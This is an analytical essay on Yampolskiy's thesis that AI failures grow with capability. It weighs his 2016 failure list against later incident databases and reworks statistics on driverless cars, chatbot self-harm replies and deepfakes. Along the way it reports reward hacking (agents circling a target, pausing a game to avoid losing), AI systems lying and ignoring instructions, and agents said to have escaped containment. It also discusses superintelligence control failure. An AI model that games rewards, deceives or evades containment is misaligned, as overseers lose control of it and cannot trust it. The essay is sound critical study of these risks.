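# Yampolskiy's thesis that AI failures grow more frequent and more severe with capability

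## What did Yampolskiy predict, and on what evidence?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In October 2016 he posted a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, in which he listed failures of AI systems from 1959 onward. From these he predicted that AI failures, and incidents that people deliberately cause with malevolent AI, would increase "in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". Capability here means how well a system can perform and over how wide a range of tasks. In the abstract, he says only that the frequency and seriousness of failures will "steadily increase", without mentioning capability.

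The stronger sentence combines several claims. "Frequency" could mean the failure count, which is the number of failures in a period, or the failure rate, which is that number divided by exposure (the amount of use in which a failure could have happened). If a fleet of cars drives ten times as far as before and has five times as many crashes, its failure count goes up while its failure rate goes down. "Severity" is how much harm a single failure does, but the sentence doesn't specify whether the typical failure gets worse or only the worst ones do. "Proportionate" ties both frequency and severity to capability, as if capability were the cause. Yampolskiy did not choose between these readings, and he attached no dates or units to the forecast.

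Yampolskiy came to AI safety from computer security, and much of his 2016 argument compares AI safety with the defence of computer systems. He told the interview show Triggernometry (2026) that his doctoral work dealt with the safety of online casinos at a time when poker-playing bots had begun to appear. He is the founding director of Louisville's Cybersecurity Lab. The host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) credited him with coining the term "AI safety".

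M. S. Spellchecker of the Microsoft Corporation, listed as the second author of the 2016 paper, is very probably Microsoft's spelling checker. In the acknowledgements, Yampolskiy refers to "the author", in the singular. Spellchecker is also listed as an author of *When Should Co-Authorship Be Given to AI?*, a paper about whether an AI that contributes to research should count as an author. Yampolskiy's other co-authors on that paper are "G. P. Transformer, Jr.", whose e-mail address is that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and "End X. Note" of Clarivate, the company that sells the reference manager EndNote.

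### What counts as a failure

Yampolskiy defines an AI failure as a mistake produced by the intelligence a system was built to show, such as an object-recognition program detecting an object that isn't there. He sets aside the accidents, some of them deadly, that software and industrial robots have caused since their early days, because the systems' intelligence had nothing to do with them. For example, he would not count a robot arm dropping a part because a bolt has sheared.

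He divides such mistakes by when they arise. Some arise during learning, when the system picks up something that only correlates with what its designers wanted. In his example, a vision program meant to recognise pictures of tanks learned to distinguish their backgrounds instead. Badly designed rewards have a similar effect. One learning program, rewarded for riding a bicycle toward a target, rode in circles around it. Another paused a video game to avoid losing, and a third kept touching a football because every touch earned credit for possession.

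Other mistakes happen in the performance phase, when the system is operating. Yampolskiy gives no concrete example of these and refers the reader to earlier writing on dangerous AI and autonomous weapons. One entry in his own list seems to fit, though he does not classify it this way. In 2011, a digital assistant told to "call me an ambulance" began addressing the user as Ambulance.

### The list

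The list has 16 entries, each a line long. One dates from 1959, two from the 1980s, and thirteen from 2010 to 2016, with ten of those from 2015 and 2016.

The oldest entry is the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program intended to handle any kind of problem. Yampolskiy records that it failed to solve real-world ones. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. In 2010 stock-trading software caused what he calls a trillion-dollar flash crash. (His footnote to this entry links to an article about software that predicts reoffending, presumably by mistake.) Peter Scott and Yampolskiy later reported in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) that the Dow Jones index dropped by about 9% for 36 minutes during that crash.

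In 2015 a robot for handling car parts grabbed a man and killed him. The following year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol but lost one of their five games, and Yampolskiy counts that loss as a failure. He also counts Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and became abusive within hours.

The remaining entries are just as mixed:

- software from 1982 that was meant to make discoveries and discovered how to cheat
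- the assistant that misunderstood the request for an ambulance
- neural networks that saw phantom objects in images of noise
- an e-mail program that suggested inappropriate replies
- image-tagging software that labelled black people as gorillas
- a filter that let adult content through
- a racially biased program for predicting reoffending
- computer-game characters that designed superweapons nobody had authorised
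- a patrol robot that ran into a child
- a self-driving car in a fatal crash

A lost board game and a false nuclear alarm each take up one line, and Yampolskiy assigns no score for harm to either.

His selection rules keep the list short. He argues that most of the AI failures that the media report result from bugs in code or mistakes in design, so he includes only failures of the intended intelligence. He also includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, although the same problems recur in later years, so a second fatal crash of a self-driving car would not be added. He leaves out failures caused by hacking or anything else intentional, so the list has no examples of the malevolent incidents that his forecast also covers.

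In the paper's acknowledgements, Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for providing examples, which hints at how he found his cases. He also names the paper's funders, including Elon Musk, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn.

Yampolskiy writes that, even with these restrictions, the timeline shows an "exponential trend". He adds that it implicitly points to events such as the "AI winter", the periods when funding and interest in the field fell sharply. He presumably means the gap between 1983 and 2010, when the timeline has no entries.

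### From the list to the forecast

Yampolskiy generalises from his cases that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He concedes that this may seem trivial, but argues that it is useful because one can substitute any task for X to get a prediction. For example, he predicts that joke-writing software will sometimes write unfunny jokes, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not, and that a robot exploring Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

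These predictions are all about narrow AI, systems built for a single domain. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, could not sort mail without substantial redesign. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could switch domains as people do. Yampolskiy treats an AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs and infers that it would be subject to all their failures. He also expects more complicated failures, in which the failures of its narrow parts combine, and a new kind of "super-failure" that might threaten humanity's existence.

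He then draws on computer security, arguing that every security system eventually fails and none is 100% secure. He says the same of every safeguard in history, citing a long list of failures outside computing that includes picked locks, forged signatures, prison escapes and hijacked aircraft. He also argues that millennia of effort have not produced a reliably safe human being, because anyone who is free to choose can deceive or be bribed, and he sees no reason to expect more success with machines.

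Yampolskiy argues that failures become more severe as AI becomes more capable. When someone breaks into an ordinary computer system, a victim loses money or privacy, or in rare cases a life, and the defenders get another chance. He considers the failures of narrow AI similarly moderate. But a single failure of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, might leave nobody in a position to try again. He also thinks such a system can't partly fail, because people either control it or they don't. In his view, it is therefore enough for cybersecurity to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to prevent every failure. He considers that unachievable and expects, at best, a system that is probably safe.

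In 2016 Yampolskiy did not conclude from these steps that the world should ban AGI. He saw no way to enforce a ban, since falling hardware costs might let a small team build the first AGI in a garage. He advised that narrow AI could supply most of the benefits anyway.

### Later versions

The journal version, Yampolskiy's *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), no longer carries Spellchecker's name. *Foresight* published it online on 27 November 2018 and in its March 2019 issue. The abstract keeps the milder forecast of a steady increase, and Yampolskiy describes the work there as a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures.

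The next year, Scott and Yampolskiy described the trend more strongly, writing that the 2018 article had listed several dozen failures and highlighted an "exponentially increasing frequency and severity". In 2016 Yampolskiy had applied the word "exponential" to the timeline as a whole. Its dated one-line entries can show how often failures occur but not how severe they are.

They also gave a reason why severity should increase with capability. People may assign larger tasks to more complex systems, so failures at those tasks have larger consequences. Their examples range from a program that writes an unfunny joke, to screening software that hires the wrong people, to a system that fails to protect a national power grid from attack. This fills a gap in the 2016 argument, which had covered little between the moderate harm of narrow AI and the total harm of a superintelligence.

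The main business of their paper, which Scott and Yampolskiy also published in the journal *Delphi*, was to sort failures along four dimensions:

- the consequences, from physical injury to cultural change, and whether they fall on individuals, corporations or communities
- the degree of human intention, from accidental to malicious
- how hard the failure would have been to prevent
- the stage in the product's life at which the fault came in

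For this purpose they used much broader criteria than Yampolskiy had in 2016. They included the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 therapy machine in the 1980s, a design flaw in Intel chips and the hacking of rental scooters. They even included Chinese censorship software that did exactly what its makers intended, reasoning that many Western observers would consider the result harmful. The 2016 criteria would have excluded all of these, so a count that adds the later cases to the earlier list combines two different kinds of things.

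In July 2020 Yampolskiy returned to the original rules in *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, an article for the website Mind Matters. Its list has 20 entries, including four additions: a 1977 program that wrote stories with too little common sense, a medical system that rated asthma patients as lower-risk, a game-playing agent that won by exploiting its reward signal without finishing the course, and an AI beauty-contest judge that marked down dark-skinned contestants. None of the four happened after 2016, so the longer list doesn't test his forecast against later years. Yampolskiy repeated the forecast almost word for word. He also admitted how much depends on the choice of entries. On the most extreme definition, he wrote, any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and every one of its bugs is an AI failure, so the list could grow almost without end.

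In a June 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy described the paper as a collection of accidents that "always are proportionate to capabilities of that system". His examples were a noughts-and-crosses program that loses a game it should have drawn and a spelling checker that misspells a word. He said he had stopped collecting accidents because there were too many, though he had also contributed a good deal to the Partnership on AI's database of them. Asked about significant damage, he agreed that no AI accident had yet been terrible in the sense of killing a billion people. He did not expect smaller accidents to serve as a warning. He compared them to vaccines, because people see that twelve have died and everyone else is still here, and research continues.

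His interviews in 2026 focus on the last step of the argument. In April he told Triggernometry that a superintelligence would have to make no mistakes, because one mistake "could be the last one". He compares hoping to build such a system to searching for a perpetual motion machine. He has also reversed his position on a ban. In September he told The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and that the world needs a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

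In the same conversation, he said that "our predictions were spot on". He was referring to an episode earlier that year in which, by his account, thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to break out of the environment meant to contain them. He meant the predictions in a 2012 paper on whether anyone can confine an AI, not the 2016 forecast.

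## Does the conclusion follow from the list?

Yampolskiy reaches his forecast by induction. He observes that the failures on his timeline become more common, generalises that every AI will eventually fail at its task, and applies this to machines far more capable than any he lists. The list supports some of these steps much better than others.

### Counts and rates

The number of failures on record in any period is the product of three quantities:

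recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × share reported

A failure enters the list only if somebody notices, publishes and records it. The list can grow because people do any of these more often, so a longer list doesn't by itself show that AI has become more likely to fail.

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, it fails once in every 1,000 uses, and journalists report 1% of the failures. That makes 1,000 failures and 10 reports. Some years later, people use its successor 100 million times in a year. The successor fails only once in every 10,000 uses, but journalists have become more interested in AI and report 2% of its failures. That makes 10,000 failures and 200 reports. The number of reports has risen twentyfold, although the failure rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

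The share of failures that gets reported is especially hard to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so even the operators' own monitoring misses many incidents. The share can also change because collectors try harder. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage them to submit more.

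Yampolskiy could answer that he meant the failure count, which rose tenfold in the example. The fall in the rate does not help the people affected by those failures. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that when a chatbot has millions of monthly users, even a small chance that it makes something up can affect thousands of them. On this reading, wider use counts in favour of the thesis. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, link the growing number of accidents to increases in both "capability and ubiquity". Capability may also drive use, because people adopt systems that work. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if AI gets better results when it is in control, people will demand that it be put in control.

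This makes the forecast about frequency much easier to defend, but also much weaker. The number of failures can rise for any product that sells well, even one that gets safer every year. Fridman cited aviation, where he thought automation had significantly reduced crashes. Yampolskiy asked in reply whether anyone would have agreed to deploy cars all at once, knowing how many Americans they would kill each year. That is a fair question about how much total harm people should accept, but it is irrelevant to whether more capable machines fail more often.

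### What a list of first occurrences can show

Because Yampolskiy lists only first occurrences, his dates show when new kinds of failure appeared and can't show how often any of them happened.

The rule also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. The longer list on Mind Matters has separate entries for the image-tagging software, the program for predicting reoffending and the beauty-contest judge, but someone who classed all three as racial bias would keep only the first. The list also includes a game-playing agent that exploited its reward signal in 2016, although it already has a 1982 entry for software that discovered how to cheat. People who run incident databases still struggle to decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

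Yampolskiy calls the trend exponential without fitting a curve to it. Forgetting alone could produce such a trend. Suppose that AI had failed in the same number of new ways every year since 1959, and that the chance of anyone recalling a failure halved every five years. In a list compiled from memory, the number of entries per year would then double every five years up to the present.

Something like this probably happened. Yampolskiy got examples from his social-media contacts. For all ten entries from 2015 and 2016, he links to a news site or a company blog, sources that did not exist in 1959 or 1983. The gap between 1983 and 2010 is also partly due to his choices. Just before the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, he describes the program that rode a bicycle in circles and the one that kept touching a football. His references date these to 1998 and 1999, but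 neither is on the list.

A defender of the thesis could reasonably say that AI had more ways to fail by 2016 than by 1983 because companies had put it to many more uses. That is very likely true, but the evidence for it is the history of the industry, and the list adds little.

The list also doesn't measure capability or severity, so it can't show that one rises with the other. The entry that could have done the most harm, the false nuclear alarm of 1983, comes third. The record of actual harm fits the thesis better, because the two entries in which somebody died date from 2015 and 2016.

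But that depends on what Yampolskiy counts as AI, since he leaves out earlier deaths involving industrial robots. Scott and Yampolskiy later described one from 1984, when a 2,500-pound robot came up behind an operator without warning and killed him. They coded it the same way as the car-factory worker's death in 2015 on all four of their dimensions: physical harm to an individual, caused by negligence, preventable with some difficulty, and arising at the design stage. It is hard to see why the list should include the 2015 death but not this one.

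The list includes no deliberate cases, so it doesn't support the part of the forecast about malevolent AI. Yampolskiy defends that part elsewhere in the paper, arguing that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, partly because it is just as likely to have all the other safety problems. Even if he is right, his argument is about how severe such incidents could be and gives no reason to expect more of them.

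### "Will eventually fail"

Yampolskiy's generalisation that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X has some mathematics behind it. If a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

As long as p is above zero, this approaches 1 as n grows. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after a million trials and over 99% after five million. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy imagined a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10^18 decisions. To have a 90% chance of making them all without a mistake, it could fail no more than about once in 3 × 10^19 decisions.

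The formula assumes that p stays the same. If engineers keep making the system safer, the result depends on how fast they do it. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failing in its first year, and that chance halves every year. Over an unlimited number of years, the yearly chances add up to 10%. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed that sum, so the system has at most a 10% chance of ever failing.

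Slower improvement isn't enough to prevent eventual failure. Suppose the chance of failure each year is 10% divided by the number of the year, so 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so if the years are independent, failure is certain in the long run. But the system would still have about a 47% chance of no failures in its first 1,000 years.

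The disagreement is therefore about whether safety can improve fast enough. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) doesn't discuss Yampolskiy's list, but it gives two reasons to doubt that safety can. The first is that every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, such as the people who program it or the device that shuts off the power, and this limits how reliable it can become. The second is that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, because it requires precise control, while a powerful system can do damage at random. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, repeats the first point and argues that arbitrarily powerful AI would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms.

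If they are right, p can't fall below some positive level, and any system that runs forever will eventually fail. Yampolskiy would add that a system able to rewrite its own code can undo whatever its makers had verified, so p might even rise.

But a minimum p does not establish his forecast. If p is constant, so is the failure rate, which gives no reason to expect failures to become more frequent. "Eventually" could also mean a very long time. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would run for a million years on average before it failed.

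For some tasks, p can be zero. At the start of his paper, Yampolskiy lists among AI's successes that computers learned to play perfect checkers in 2007. A program that plays perfectly can go wrong only through a hardware fault or an ordinary bug, and he doesn't count those as AI failures. He accepted in the interview with Fridman that people can verify small, deterministic programs. He is concerned about systems that keep learning and act in the physical world, where nobody can write down all the right answers in advance.

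Yampolskiy also states the claim in a way that no evidence could refute. If your security system has not failed, he writes, "just wait longer". However long a system has worked, one can always say that it will fail later. He could make the claim testable by predicting that a particular system will fail within a stated amount of use.

His historical examples don't settle the matter either. People have picked locks and hijacked aircraft, so each type of safeguard has failed somewhere, but it doesn't follow that every lock will eventually be picked or every aircraft hijacked.

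### From more abilities to more failures

Yampolskiy expects an AGI to have all the failures of narrow AI because it would have all of narrow AI's abilities. But a system that can do more tasks may also do each of the old ones better. For example, in 2011 an assistant began calling its user Ambulance because it had misunderstood an ordinary English sentence. A system that understood English better could do the same job without making that mistake.

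The number of ways to fail grows with the range of tasks, but the number of failures may not. Suppose a narrow system handles 10 tasks and fails at each once in 100 attempts, while a general system handles 100 tasks and fails at each once in 10,000. If each system does each of its tasks 1,000 times, the narrow system fails 100 times and the general system fails 10 times, even though the general system does ten times as much work and can fail at ten times as many things.

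Yampolskiy's prediction that failures will combine is better supported. Ten abilities can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred in 4,950, so the opportunities for one ability to disrupt another grow much faster than the number of abilities. Williams and Yampolskiy base their account of AI accidents partly on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in complicated ways.

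Testing gets harder too. Yampolskiy told Fridman that testers of a narrow system know its edge cases and what the right answers look like, but a general system has an "infinite test surface".

These are good reasons to expect surprises from general systems, but the number of failures depends partly on how well people manage the complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy also draw on high reliability theory, which studies how some organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents.

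### From narrow AI to superintelligence

The last step extends the forecast to failures from which humanity could not recover. No list of past failures can include one, because nobody would survive to record it. Yampolskiy can use this point against anyone who finds the record so far reassuring, but it also means that he can't cite earlier cases as evidence that such a failure is coming.

Yampolskiy's own account makes the extrapolation harder to justify. His forecast treats all AI failures as one series, with severity growing in proportion to capability, but he calls the situation with superintelligence "fundamentally different". The more different it is, the less we can learn about it from past failures such as rude chatbots and mislabelled photographs.

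Yampolskiy gave Fridman a reason why more capable systems could fail more severely. Today's systems can do only a limited amount of damage, so when they fail, "that's all we get", while a system able to affect all of humanity could do damage on that scale. This is a plausible account of the worst case, but it doesn't show how bad a typical failure would be. A large airliner can kill far more people than a light aircraft can, but most airliner faults cause at worst a delay.

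Cappelen and colleagues make a similar argument without a list of cases. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and nothing on Yampolskiy's list qualifies. They then assume, in a premise they call "Getting Worse", that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Because the premise is about expectations, it allows that a powerful AI might fail harmlessly, perhaps because it had helped build better safeguards.

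If failure is also certain, they argue, safety measures can do harm. A measure that only postpones the first failure lets AI become more powerful before it happens, much as chalk lets a climber who is bound to fall get higher before she falls.

They consider several replies. One is to limit the damage when the failure comes, so that severity need not rise with capability. Another is that people may learn more from a serious first failure than from a minor one, though Yampolskiy has ruled out learning from the failure of a superintelligence. The permanent ban he now supports would avoid the failure by preventing the rise in capability.

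The case for caution doesn't depend on a trend. If a technology had even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, which would justify great care whether AI failures had been rising or falling since 1959. But 16 failures that humanity survived can't justify the 1% estimate. That would take arguments about how a superintelligence would behave and whether people could control it.

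The remaining induction is fairly modest. Between 1959 and 2016, people kept finding new uses for AI, and some of the resulting systems failed in ways their makers had not intended. It is reasonable to expect the same of the next new use. But Yampolskiy collected only failures, so his list doesn't show how many systems worked without trouble, and without that number we can't estimate how likely the next one is to fail.

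## Have AI failures become more frequent?

Since Yampolskiy published his list, several groups have started to record AI failures systematically, and their counts have risen steeply. A few researchers have also tried to compare the number of failures with the amount of use, which is much harder, and their results differ between kinds of AI.

### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles, which human editors then check. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and that most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, manual checking improves the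 records but delays new entries, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and everything else. AIM collects far more than the AIID this way, including some things that few people would call a near miss, such as Elon Musk's warning that AI could drive humanity extinct, which AIM listed as a hazard in December 2026.

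The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, is broader still, because it includes public controversies about AI and algorithms as well as incidents.

### The counts

The AIID listed fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Stanford HAI counted 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

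More recent figures come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which numbers its entries in sequence. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gave the entry numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton (2026) covered November 2025 to January 2026, and a second Atherton (2026) covered May to July 2026. The gap between the last two ranges gives the count for February to April 2026. By mid-November 2026, the database's front page showed entry 1828.

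| Period | New AIID entries |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | at least 210 |

The last period is only about two weeks longer than the others, so the database has been growing by about 60 entries a month, up from 34 a year earlier.

But these are the dates when editors added the entries, and some of the events are years old. Atherton warns against using the clusters to measure how often harm occurs. While looking into fake videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July are about Kosovo, which reflects his search rather than a sudden rise in AI harm there.

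AIM has also grown quickly. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in it earlier in 2026, and the OECD showed about 19,565 by 3 December.

### What gets recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. One of their examples, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, would probably fail several of these filters, whereas a fatal crash involving a driverless car would very likely pass them all.

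Because an event must pass every filter to be counted, small changes in the pass rates compound. If half of all events get through each filter, about 1.6% end up in the database. If 60% get through each, about 4.7% do. That increase would triple the count without any change in how often AI fails.

A single disclosure can have a much larger effect. In September 2026 OpenAI spoke of dozens of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Within days, the news site Axios put the number in the tens of thousands, across more than one company, according to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). Most caused no known real-world harm. They still outnumber all the incidents in the AIID several times over, so a database that logged each one would show a large jump due entirely to disclosure.

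Databases can also overcount incidents. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots responding badly to users at risk of self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025 and eight for 2024. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024.

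Comparing incidents with all AI news roughly corrects for media attention. OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related news events stayed stable, and the OECD now describes the share as having fallen. AIM's count has therefore grown no faster than AI news generally. This comparison still doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of news stories about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

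### Misuse in the databases

Many of the entries are not AI failures in Yampolskiy's 2016 sense. For example, Stanford HAI describes scammers who used deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. Some of his fans sent money, and one woman nearly divorced her husband, but the AI did what the scammers wanted.

Such cases make up a large part of the AIID. Among the 148 entries for May to July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations and 12 under synthetic sexual imagery, together 43% of the total. Most of these are deliberate misuse, though a few involve AI errors, such as a report that the chatbot Grok had labelled a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake. The batch also has many entries that would fit the 2016 definition, including invented citations in legal filings and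 a delivery robot that crashed into a glass bus shelter.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, shows that the proportion of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, while the proportion due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. These trends are provisional because, according to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, nobody has yet systematically validated the classifications.

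The number of capability failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If they went from 40% of 90 incidents to 20% of 360, their number would double from 36 to 72. The number of failures in the 2016 sense has therefore probably grown, but more slowly than the headline counts. A defender of Yampolskiy could count the misuse incidents towards the other part of his forecast, which is about incidents that people cause deliberately. Those incidents would then be evidence about what people do with AI, and could not also count as evidence that AI fails more often at its own tasks.

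The Loss of Control Observatory keeps a count closer to his definition. It collects reports of AI systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape their users' control. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number in June. The increase could mean that the systems behaved worse, more people were using them, or more users reported what they saw.

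### Driverless cars

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how much people use a system, and for driverless cars they have unusually good data. California requires every company that tests such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compares the 75 driverless-car incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025 with these reports.

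The monthly numbers in the two records are only weakly correlated. From January 2019 onward, the correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.199 at most.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They did this once with the AIID data and once with the official data. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

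κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers report an 85-month overlap between the two records, although January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. Journalists follow driverless cars closely, so if news reports are a poor measure of their collisions, they are unlikely to be a better measure of failures in less visible uses of AI.

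Abraham and colleagues then calculated incidents per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024, the period for which they had mileage. Monthly incidents stayed nearly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. This decline was not statistically significant, because chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant (p = 0.274).

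The incidents in this calculation also appear to come from the AIID, which the study had just shown to be a poor guide to collisions. The rate could have fallen because journalists lost interest in minor crashes. The study contains no evidence that driverless cars became more dangerous per mile, and only weak evidence that they became safer.

Their use has grown very fast since then. Mengesha and colleagues cite announcements by the robotaxi company Waymo that its cars had driven 100 million autonomous miles by July 2025 and over 200 million by February 2026. The cars covered as much distance in about seven months as in all the years before. If the crash rate stayed the same, the added distance alone would double the total number of crashes.

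### Chatbots and self-harm

No authority collects reports on chatbots comparable to California's mileage reports. Mengesha and colleagues used several public sources to estimate the number of conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot either encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

They first estimated how many people in the United States used chatbots each week. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American, they arrived at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied this percentage to the whole period. Based on OpenAI's evaluations of how its models respond, they assumed that 60% of responses were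 undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | ×0.57 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell to roughly 0.57 of its former level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55; it should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57.) Meanwhile, matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, so anyone who relied on the database would have missed that the problem was becoming less common per conversation.

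The yearly totals also don't show that the weekly number of harmful conversations rose and then fell. On the paper's own assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024, which is 60% of 0.15% of 34 million. The number had climbed well above that by the summer of 2025, then dropped when OpenAI changed its models. For December 2025, the same calculation with 8% of responses undesirable instead of 60% gives about 29,000, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold.

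All of this depends heavily on figures from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its models have improved. Its evaluations used especially challenging conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the company's figures to every other chatbot, although Google had published no equivalent for Gemini. Companion chatbots that play a character may not have improved in the same way, and they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

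The researchers assumed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then ran simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In 58.6% of the results, use grew while harm per conversation fell, a combination they call "Mitigating". Harm per conversation rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% were unclassifiable. A falling rate is therefore the most likely reading, but it is far from certain.

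### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are the clearest case in which the adjusted number went up. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They added up the stars, which work like bookmarks, that users had given to eight leading deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. They also adjusted for media attention using data on Google searches for "deepfake".

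After these adjustments, incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, at 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run average. The adjusted level was nearly flat over those months, so the data show a single lasting rise rather than steady growth. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023.

The result held when the researchers changed how quickly stars lose their weight and varied other settings. But these checks don't show that stars track use. A programmer may star a program out of curiosity, and a scammer can use a paid deepfake website without starring anything. If use grew faster than the number of stars, the adjusted figure would rise even if each deepfake did no more harm than before.

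Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote this study, were more cautious. They judged that the trend in deepfake scams could not be classified, because attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail.

### Frontier AI as a whole

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, made a broader comparison for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They are more pessimistic about the worst losses than about how often incidents occur. Lead author Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a commercial interest in whether the technology is insurable.

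The researchers built an incident index and a usage index, each set to 1 in 2023. For the incident index, they averaged four series: AIID entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and the moderation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. For the usage index, they combined the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access. They counted the spending twice.

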